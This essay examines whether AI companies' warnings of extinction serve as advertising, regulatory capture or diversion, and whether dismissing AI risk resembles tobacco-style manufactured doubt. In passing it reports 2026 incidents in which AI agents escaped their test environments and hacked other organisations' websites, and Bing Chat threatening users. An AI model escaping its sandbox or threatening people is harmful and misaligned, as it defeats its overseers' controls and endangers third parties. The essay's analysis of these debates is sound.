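Some technology executives seem to regard alarm about AI as bad for business, and in 2026 they have mostly kept their public message optimistic. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, called AI an "equalizer" at a Washington conference in March, according to Axios' *AI optimism collides with public fear* (2026), though she also urged rival companies to cooperate on safety. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that Americans' low trust in AI is contributing to an innovation gap that favours China. Gizmodo describes Huang and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, as softening their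 message about jobs, from AI replacing workers to AI assisting them.

Lovely's comparison is a good answer to the claim that the whole technology industry is behind the warnings, but a weaker answer to a narrower theory about OpenAI and Anthropic, because the companies in the table sell different things. Apple sells phones, and warnings about AI don't make people buy them. Nvidia benefits from belief in powerful AI, but limits on training would cut demand for its chips. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google can pay for AI out of older, profitable businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have had to raise most of their money on the promise of what future models will do, so they have more to gain from making those models sound powerful.

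Even so, two facts count against the narrower theory. Leaders of Google DeepMind have also said that AI could cause human extinction, and its parent company does not need to raise money from outside investors. Microsoft and Amazon, major investors in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively, would profit if alarm raised the value of their stakes, yet their chief executives have done little to spread it. A simpler explanation is that people who already expected AI to be momentous set out to build it. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

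Lovely also compared the same speakers over time. In January 2023 Altman described the worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us". By that November he was saying he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay about AI's future did not mention extinction. In October 2023 Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%. A year later he would not give a number, and said the last thing he wanted was to slow down. Lovely concluded that as their companies grew, both men came under pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators to sound more cheerful. If alarm were good for fundraising, they should have sounded more alarmed as they raised more money.

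A commenter on Lovely's post suggested that Altman had talked up the danger while OpenAI needed support, then stopped doing so once safety became expensive. Lovely largely agreed that this was possible, though he guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015. Warnings of danger could have helped OpenAI attract idealistic engineers and donors when it was a small research organisation, then become a burden once it was a large company with products to sell.

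In 2026 warnings from inside the industry grew loud again, while OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering stock market listings. Critics see the timing as evidence for the advertising theory. Anthropic's handling of its own accidents that autumn does not fit the theory well, because a company that used frightening stories about its models as advertising would be expected to seek attention for them. Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents that affected government websites. According to Curi, Amodei did not mention the incidents at a meeting with President Trump in late September. The company told officials on 8 October and then published a blog post on a Friday evening, the traditional time for releasing bad news. Anthropic says it briefed the government once its reviews were complete.

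## The view that warnings serve to shape regulation and divert attention

Warnings of catastrophe could benefit an AI company by swaying lawmakers in its favour, even if they frighten its customers. Some critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. In their view, the biggest companies want strict safety rules because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. Others suspect that the companies talk about future machines to divert attention from regulating the products they sell now.

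A company that uses warnings to seek regulatory capture wants more regulation, while one that uses them to divert attention wants less. The same company could want both, with strict rules for future models and lenient ones for current products. But evidence for one accusation can count against the other, so each needs to be tested separately.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) offers the best-known model of how self-interest and sincerity combine to produce a rule. When Yandle, an economist, began reviewing proposed regulations for the US government in 1976, he found that some businesses were afraid he would get rid of costly rules. He concluded that companies want protection from competition, and that a carefully written rule can provide it while seeming only to serve the public. London's weavers did this in the thirteenth century, when they got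 a clause into Magna Carta that required all cloth in the realm to match London's dimensions.

The model's name comes from laws that closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws because they thought it wrong to drink on the Sabbath. Bootleggers supported the laws because, as Lee explains in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, legal alcohol competed with their untaxed moonshine. The bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to get a law passed, so they needed the Baptists' moral case. Yandle thought such alliances did best when the public was already worried about a real problem, as it was about alcohol.

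The charge of capture doesn't require anyone to lie or conspire, so showing that the warnings are sincere doesn't fully answer it. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) calls the charge clearly false, partly because AI experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried as those with ties. This is good evidence that the worry is sincere. But sincere people outside the industry are the Baptists in Yandle's model, and their existence doesn't rule out bootleggers. A bootlegger's support also doesn't make a law bad. Whether AI developers should need a licence depends mostly on how dangerous their models are, not on who would profit from the licences.

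### The call for licences

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability. The agency could withdraw a licence from a developer that broke its safety standards. In his testimony Altman also asked that no new law stop innovation by "smaller companies, open source models, researchers" working on a smaller scale (quoted in Leach, 2026, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*).

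Critics soon called this an attempt at regulatory capture. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of lobbying for it. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, wrote in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch, that companies training large models had pushed governments to burden their competitors. He was especially concerned about the effect on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

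The accusers have interests too. Meta was giving away open-weight models that a licensing agency might have restricted, and Sacks is a venture capitalist. Ng said he strongly favoured open source. He also cautioned that any one person's motives are hard to guess, and said he preferred to argue about what a policy would do. Joe Lonsdale is a more unusual critic because he has invested in Anthropic and might profit if its rivals failed. He still warned, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*, that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI were promoting could create an oligopoly. His investment in Anthropic gives the warning some extra weight, though he also backs start-ups that such rules might hurt.

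Some people who suspect regulatory capture still support regulation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

### Who can afford a safety rule

Suppose a safety rule costs every AI company $5 million a year for audits, lawyers and paperwork, regardless of size. One large company has revenue of $5 billion a year, and ten small ones have $25 million each. Before compliance costs, each company earns a profit of 10% of revenue. The table shows annual profits under different versions of the rule.

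| Situation | Large company | Each small company |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $500 million | $2.5 million |
| Rule for everyone, at first | $495 million | Loss of $2.5 million |
| Rule for everyone, after the small companies close and their customers move to the large one | $520 million | Closed |
| Rule only for companies with revenue above $500 million | $495 million | $2.5 million |

The rule costs the large company $5 million, or 0.1% of its revenue, and costs each of its ten small rivals 20% of theirs. If all ten close and the large company takes over their customers, it gains $250 million in revenue and $25 million in profit. Each rival's customers are worth $2.5 million a year in profit, so the large company comes out ahead only if at least three rivals close.

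A threshold reverses the result, because the small companies are exempt and stay open while the large one pays $5 million and gets nothing in return. A small company that grows past the threshold will by then be earning about $50 million a year and can afford to comply. Altman's proposal also had a threshold, covering only models above a certain level of capability, so it would have been an odd way to try to crush start-ups.

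But a threshold doesn't protect everyone. OpenAI's most serious rivals are large companies, and a rule can hurt some of them for reasons other than cost. If a licence required developers to control how people use their models, an open-weight developer couldn't comply, because it loses that control as soon as somebody downloads the model. Start-ups that build on free models would then suffer too, even if the law exempted them. A threshold defined by computing power can also catch more companies as computing gets cheaper.

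Licences are also riskier than compliance costs because an agency can refuse them. The usual cautionary example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and, according to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), never approved a new trunk carrier in 40 years. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is especially likely in AI because the technology changes fast, the companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few of them hold most of the resources. A regulator might rely on the companies to explain what a sensible safety test is, and they could then steer the rules without bribing or deceiving anyone.

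*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, among others. Like the AI companies, any of these groups might try to use a central AI regulator to protect itself, and would probably want rules that hurt OpenAI.

By late 2026 the companies were asking for more than licences. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. A limit on how capable models may become is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because it restricts the leading companies first and gives the others time to catch up. It could still benefit the leaders, because they spend enormous sums to keep pace with one another and a joint limit would let them all spend less. Cigarette makers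 benefited in a similar way from agreeing not to compete on safety.

Capture is therefore a risk of AI regulation, and the largest companies would probably benefit from some forms of regulation. It is much less certain that they warn about AI in order to get them. Altman's testimony fits an honest wish for safety rules about as well as it fits a scheme, and companies' responses to actual bills are better evidence of what they wanted.

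### The accusation of diversion

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026), Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with dangers that have not happened yet. This makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the people who built the systems can control them. He considers the strategy radically new, since even the nuclear power industry always played down the risk of catastrophe.

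Kayser-Bril supports this with a sequence of events. Early policy documents, such as those from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021, did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in training the most powerful models, but none of them paused. At the time, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the industry leaders' statement about extinction and moments later praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

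Some of the evidence for this view is weaker than it looks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised the call for a pause, and its signatories included independent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign. The White House's main report on AI from October 2016 did mention that superintelligent machines could make humans extinct, and advised that this possibility should have little influence on current policy, though Kayser-Bril may have had another document in mind. Von der Leyen's speech is better evidence that politicians took up the companies' language. But European leaders also feared falling behind America and China, and that fear alone would explain a weaker AI Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that executives planned the strategy in a secret meeting. He thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked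 and kept telling it.

Sarah Shoker, the former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar complaint about the warnings of autumn 2026. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, she objects that people are again discussing existential risk at the expense of present dangers, such as military AI systems that already help to kill people. The report also lists surveillance, the environmental effects of data centres and uncontrolled hacking incidents among the subjects the companies would rather avoid. The hacking incidents are a poor example for this argument, because in some of them AI agents got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' websites, which is a small version of what the warnings describe.

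Companies can also benefit from accusing others of diverting attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, among those who wanted distant threats to get less attention. Both worked for companies that would have had to follow any rules about those threats.

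### Testing diversion on readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea on 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening paragraphs, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were, and how much they would matter.

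The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's. The last column gives the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

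| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
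| Their impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is statistically clear. The one decrease, of 0.42 points in the second experiment, narrowly missed the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than extinction, and more likely to cause them. This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about discrimination or job losses, at least right afterwards. Months of such coverage might have a different effect.

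Talk of extinction may not hold the public's attention well enough to divert it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want more public pressure for AI regulation, and they argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting campaigns. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about everyday matters, such as jobs, relationships or mental health, raised more concern.

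### Agendas and budgets

Survey participants can worry more about every risk at once, but institutions have limited time and money. If a committee holds ten hearings a year on AI and devotes four to extinction, only six are left for everything else, even if every member cares about discrimination as much as before. The same goes for an agency's staff or a foundation's grants. Warnings about extinction could therefore divert attention in politics even if they don't in individual readers. But the totals can also change. If alarm about extinction leads the committee to hold fifteen hearings on AI, four on extinction still leave eleven for other harms, one more than the original ten.

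Swoboda and colleagues broke this kind of argument into steps. As they reconstruct it, critics claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The critics then infer that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They note that investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right.

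"Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk" concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but concedes that some trade-offs are real. Money spent on cleaning training data to reduce bias, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction. The paper relies on fairly few examples, and co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Still, the burden of proof lies with those who say that warnings have diverted attention, and they have offered little evidence.

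Counts of what journalists and officials discuss give little support to the accusation that warnings of extinction divert attention from present harms. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort the harms in 12,385 news articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. In the United States, 37.3% of the articles covered socioeconomic and environmental harms, and 31.1% covered misuse by malicious people. Only 20.0% covered failures and safety problems in AI systems, a category that includes ordinary malfunctions as well as extinction. Extinction did not crowd everything else out of the news, but the study can't show whether present harms would have had more coverage without it.

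Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read all 18 reports that AI committees in US states had published. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 61% of them and misinformation in 44%. None discussed AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, a risk that appears in 48% of the research papers the researchers used for comparison. Only two or three reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. The committees did neglect present harms, but they did so by discussing the benefits of AI in much more depth than its risks.

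Leach analysed six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, including the one at which Altman proposed licences. She identified three ideas that industry witnesses kept repeating and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and America must lead. In her view, these ideas, above all the promised benefits, led senators to pass over the harms AI was already causing. If so, exaggerated claims about what AI can do distracted the senators more than warnings about its risks did.

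The best evidence for diversion comes from national governments, where the leading AI companies have concentrated their efforts. O'Sullivan points out in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour but placed its strictest requirements on models trained with computing power above a set threshold. Britain set up a taskforce, now part of its AI Security Institute, to work mainly on extreme risks. These choices directed staff and money towards future dangers, but they don't show that other work lost any. The American threshold also counts against the charge of regulatory capture, since it spared small developers.

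Even a proven shift of money would be a distraction only if the money had been better spent before. A House of Lords committee warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from nearer threats, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee also thought those fears were exaggerated, though it did not rule out catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would consider the same shift right and overdue.

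## The view that dismissing AI risk is the manufactured doubt

People who worry about AI often reply that the deceivers are those who call the danger negligible, just as cigarette makers after 1953 cast doubt on the evidence that smoking was harmful. Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, gave an early version of this argument in 2018. He asked whether companies might come to use doubt about superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) as a political tool.

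### A warning from 2018

Baum distinguished intellectual scepticism, which seeks to understand a question better, from politicised scepticism, which people express publicly for another purpose, such as stopping a law. He admitted that the two can overlap, since one statement can serve both purposes. A politicised sceptic may also believe what they are saying.

Baum had several reasons to expect that AI companies would follow the tobacco industry in manufacturing doubt. Some of the world's largest corporations were developing the technology and would want to protect their profits from regulation. They could quote plenty of honest sceptics, and the doubt would last because nobody could settle the question by experiment. The experts best placed to judge the danger of AI were also building it, which Baum compared to leaving research on smoking and cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco. Some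 of the companies also ran the search engines and social networks through which the public would follow the debate.

Yet Baum found little sign that any of this had begun. Sceptics were not running advertising campaigns or other expensive operations, and they mostly did not attack their opponents. He noted one exception, an article by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni that included a quotation comparing the philosopher Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni apologised for it. A survey had found 45 projects to build AI with general, human-like abilities, and only two of them dismissed concern about its risks. In a companion paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), Baum saw "only hints" that AI companies were spreading falsehoods about safety.

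That baseline no longer holds. By 2026 opponents of AI regulation were paying influencers and funding super PACs, US political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The president's adviser on AI had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. But Baum never assumed that the sceptics were wrong, and he noted that a company might instead express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation.

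### Calls for more evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the fullest recent case against the sceptics. It warns against demands that governments wait for better evidence of harm before regulating AI. Governor Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed California's bill on catastrophic risk. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new rules until people understood what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. The paper argues that such demands can serve as a "Deny and Delay Playbook", in which an industry exaggerates scientific uncertainty until it is too late to act. This resembles a tactic on Goldberg and Vandenberg's list, questioning causation despite strong evidence.

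To illustrate the resemblance, they print three quotations with the subject blacked out and invite readers to guess which is about AI. In one, a cancer doctor tells the US Congress in 1965 to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence" about tobacco. In another, the physicist Fred Singer writes in 1990 that climate science is "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third comes from a 2024 letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed the California bill, arguing that it focused on hypothetical risks that current evidence did not support.

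The similarity between the quotations is weak evidence, because anyone who opposes a law for lack of evidence will use this sort of language, whether or not the evidence is lacking. The doctor's position was unreasonable because the US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Calling Lofgren's position unreasonable for the same reason would require showing that comparable evidence about AI existed in 2024.

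Their finding about disclosure is more solid. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers published an article arguing that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. According to Casper and colleagues, five of the seventeen had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president of AI research at Meta, and others had co-founded companies such as World Labs and Databricks. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but didn't say which. Hiding one's involvement is another of the tactics Goldberg and Vandenberg identify, and policymakers reading the article deserved to know about these ties.

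Still, poor disclosure does not amount to a commissioned campaign. Casper and colleagues reported no such ties for the other twelve authors, and the article called for incident reporting and a registry, which an industry lobbyist would be unlikely to request. Casper and colleagues also warn against a one-dimensional view of people who want more evidence, and they thank Bommasani for discussing the subject with them.

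They also fault Microsoft for keeping quiet about Bing Chat, an assistant that threatened some of its users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Its silence is a mild case of suppressing incriminating information, because users had already publicised the threats and nobody has found that Microsoft knew of a serious danger and hid it.

Casper and colleagues' best argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, is that uncertainty about AI risk shouldn't delay rules that produce evidence about it. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Ignorance about an ingredient may be a good reason to postpone banning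 it, but it is a poor reason to postpone labels, because labels supply the missing information. The paper lists fifteen measures that would produce evidence about AI, such as registering large models, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. As of February 2025, the United States had fully adopted one of them, a government institute for AI safety.

This gives a fair way to tell some honest sceptics from dishonest ones. People who sincerely want more evidence should usually welcome rules that produce it, whereas a company that benefits from uncertainty would rather preserve it. The test is imperfect, since an honest sceptic might oppose a reporting rule because of its cost or because they expect stricter rules to follow. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require.

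Hiscott's *Smokescreen* (2025), an article for AI Frontiers, makes much the same case for a wider audience. It proposes similar policies and ends with the same quotation from S. J. Green, a former research head at British American Tobacco, who called a demand for scientific proof "usually the first reaction of the guilty", though innocent people ask for proof too. Because of this overlap, the article should not count as independent support. Hiscott adds an accusation of misrepresented data, that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned model to a public ranking and released a different one. If so, Meta misled people about how good its model was, which is capability hype and has little to do with doubt about danger. Hiscott also concedes that the analogy with tobacco has limits, because some leading figures in AI talk openly about the risks.

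### Dividing the opposition

Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, accuse the industry of keeping its opponents apart, a tactic that is not on Goldberg and Vandenberg's list. Artists and writers were already losing work to AI, while people in other professions thought they had time to wait. Park and Tegmark argue that powerful people with a stake in AI encourage this waiting by playing down future dangers. This reverses the charge of diversion, since present harms are now said to distract people from future ones.

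They support it with a mathematical model of a war fought in separate battles. The people resisting AI are split into *m* parts. The side promoting it is *s* times as strong in total and is split into *n* parts. In each battle, one part from each side fights, and each part's chance of winning is its share of the two parts' combined strength. For the resisters, this chance is 1/(1 + *sm*/*n*). A side wins the war once its victories outnumber its defeats by the number of parts on the other side.

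Suppose the AI side is twice as strong as the resisters and has two parts. If the resisters are united, they win half the battles on average and have a 33% chance of winning the war. If they split into two parts, each part wins only a third of its battles, and their chance of winning the war falls to 20%. With three parts, it falls to 11%. Park and Tegmark show that resisters will refuse to make the sacrifices needed to unite if they are short-sighted, underestimate the harm, expect to gain from AI, or feel sure of either defeat or victory.

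The model explains why an industry might want divided opponents. The only evidence Park and Tegmark offer that the AI industry has tried to divide them is a table of remarks by its leaders. The table lists Andrew Ng's remark that worrying about AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars as encouraging complacency, and Sam Altman's remark that AI will probably end the world as encouraging defeatism. If both cheerful and gloomy remarks fit the theory, almost anything an executive says will fit it. Park and Tegmark acknowledge that the remarks do not prove any intent to divide people.

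The accusers' historical examples are better documented than their claim about AI companies. The plastics industry promoted recycling even though scientists it had commissioned warned in 1973 that sorting the waste was "infeasible". Nobody has produced a comparable document from an AI company. The accusers have a position to defend too, since Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.

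### Honest reasons to dismiss the danger

Yann LeCun, probably the best-known scientist who dismisses the risk of extinction, was working for Meta when he made the remarks that Park and Tegmark quote. He argued that AI was still far too limited for the question to matter: "Why debate human-level AI when we can't approach dog-level intelligence yet?" He also argued that people will design the machines and can make them like a brilliant employee who has no wish to take over.

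LeCun's first argument looks weaker now than when he made it. The second is still open, and depends on whether developers can solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. If they can, he may be right even about machines far more capable than today's. His employer stood to benefit from both arguments, but that doesn't mean he made either insincerely.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject both utopian and dystopian visions that treat it as a separate species. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" means neither mundane nor predictable, because the word is easy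 to misread.

By November 2026 their position fell short of dismissal. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this will set the pace of its effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless they are reformed. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which many forecasts of catastrophe depend on, and have begun to test it. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers AI agents had written.

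They also do not oppose precautions. They think society should rely on many defences against AI risks, above all resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), written with people who expect much faster change, accepts that alignment is unsolved and supports independent audits, transparency from developers and keeping AI from controlling critical systems by itself. This support for audits distinguishes their position from that of a tobacco company's hired expert, who would not have asked for audits of cigarettes.

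The weak point in Narayanan and Kapoor's case is the argument in their 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*, that the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI cannot be meaningfully estimated because there are no past data against which to calibrate a prediction. This is a reasonable objection to a precise figure, but it applies equally to a low one, so it does not support the claim that the risk is negligible. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before the one that destroyed it, and that this record led engineers to neglect safety warnings.

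Older researchers have another reason for doubt, because they have seen colleagues promise human-like machines before and fail to deliver them. In Britain, a critical report in 1973 led the government's research council to slash its support for AI. Baum suggests that researchers who remember such episodes distrust grand predictions and also want to protect their field's reputation. Protecting that reputation is an interest, though a much weaker one than a cigarette company's.

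Many people who dismiss the danger have no stake in the industry. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* (2026) complains that the political left has largely refused to engage seriously with the subject. Park and Tegmark themselves attribute some of the artists' complacency in 2022 to critics who were tired of AI hype, including Emily Bender. Voicing doubt can also put people at a disadvantage. An artist writing in Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* describes policy discussions in which people apologise for sounding sceptical and seem to gain credibility by insisting that they are not sceptics.

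### Measured harm and forecast harm

The comparison with tobacco is weakest on the kind of harm in dispute. Tobacco companies cast doubt on a harm that researchers had already measured in their customers. The claim that an AI takeover might kill people is a forecast about machines that mostly do not exist yet. The probability of extinction is not the kind of knowable fact that Goldberg and Vandenberg's definition requires, so nobody needs to manufacture doubt about it.

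Climate change falls in between. Exxon also cast doubt on forecasts, but its own scientists had made them. Baum notes that those forecasts rested largely on basic chemistry and thermodynamics, whereas predictions about superintelligence rest on ideas about intelligence, which nobody understands nearly as well. An AI company could still do what Exxon did by telling the public there was nothing to fear while privately expecting a catastrophe. Proving that would take evidence of its leaders' private beliefs, which Casper, Hiscott, Park and their co-authors do not offer.

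AI agents escaped their tests in the hacking incidents of 2026, so part of the dispute, whether agents ever evade their developers' controls, is now about past events rather than forecasts. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, names a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as one of the triggers for that September's alarm. Anyone who tells the public that agents cannot evade these controls is denying a knowable fact, and if the speaker runs an AI company, the comparison with the tobacco industry becomes fair.

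The incidents do not measure the chance of extinction, though. An argument from a hacked website to human extinction has to assume that later agents will be far more capable, that developers will not have solved the problem by then, and that nobody will be able to stop them. Sinha, who knew about the incident, still thinks the panic about rogue machines is as misguided as the utopian hype. The incidents should have made a reasonable sceptic more worried, but how much more is a matter of judgement, and a sceptic who became only slightly more worried is not necessarily dishonest.

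### When dissent does harm

Philosophers of science have tried to define when disagreement starts to obstruct science rather than help it. *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) bases its answer on inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. One of its examples is bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles the hormone oestrogen. Ninety percent of government-funded studies of low doses found an association with harm, and none of the industry-funded ones did. Some of the industry-funded studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen. This choice made the studies likely to miss any harm and broke an accepted standard for selecting test animals.

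Biddle and Leuschner propose four conditions that together are enough to make dissent harmful. The table applies them to smoking and to doubts about extinction from AI.

| Condition | Smoking and cancer | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejecting the claim would have severe consequences | Met | Met |
| The dissenting research breaks accepted standards | Met | Unclear, because such forecasts have few accepted standards |
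| The dissenters guard against risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public | Met | Often met, since many sceptics oppose strict rules until the evidence is stronger |
| The two kinds of risk fall on different people | Met: companies profited and smokers fell ill | Partly met: companies would bear much of the cost of needless rules, but extinction would kill their owners too |

An honest AI sceptic can therefore meet most of the conditions just by doubting the danger and opposing strict laws. It is mainly the condition about standards that distinguishes good dissent from bad, and that condition is the hardest to apply to AI.

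Other tests have similar problems. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, in *The Fight Against Doubt*, argue that every proposed way of identifying bad dissent also catches good science. Furman's review of the book, also titled *The Fight against Doubt*, gives their examples for the most popular test, which is whether someone has a financial stake. Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety, had investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the United Nations' climate panel, had investments in alternative energy. A rule against listening to people with a financial stake would have excluded both. In AI, it would exclude LeCun's doubts, Amodei's warnings and the views of many of the people who know the systems best.

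Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, tries to save the idea by replacing some of its conditions. One new condition is that dissenters must not set a standard of evidence that they know certain results could hardly ever meet. He describes a company researcher who fed ladybirds on genetically modified corn and found that almost all of them had died after eight days. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe. A sceptic who demands proof that AI will cause a catastrophe before accepting any rules makes a similar mistake, since only the catastrophe could supply that proof. Asking to see agents evade realistic safeguards, however, sets a standard that evidence can meet. Applying this test does not require knowing who pays the sceptic.

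Miller also considers disputes in which each side thinks the other's policy is the dangerous one. For example, people who denied that HIV causes AIDS claimed that AIDS drugs were making patients ill. Miller advises following whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge, and he trusts a consensus most when varied evidence supports it and very different people share it. This approach settles the dispute about HIV, but it cannot settle the one about AI and extinction because experts have not reached a consensus on it.

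False accusations also do harm. The public health researcher Michael Siegel had testified for smoking bans in more than fifty cities before he began to criticise anti-smoking groups for exaggerating the immediate effects of second-hand smoke. In *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects*, he reports that other campaigners accused him of taking tobacco money, called him a traitor and expelled him from a discussion list. He had been trying to protect the movement's credibility. *On allegations of invasive species denialism*, about a similar quarrel among ecologists, warns that unfounded charges of denial further erode public trust in science.

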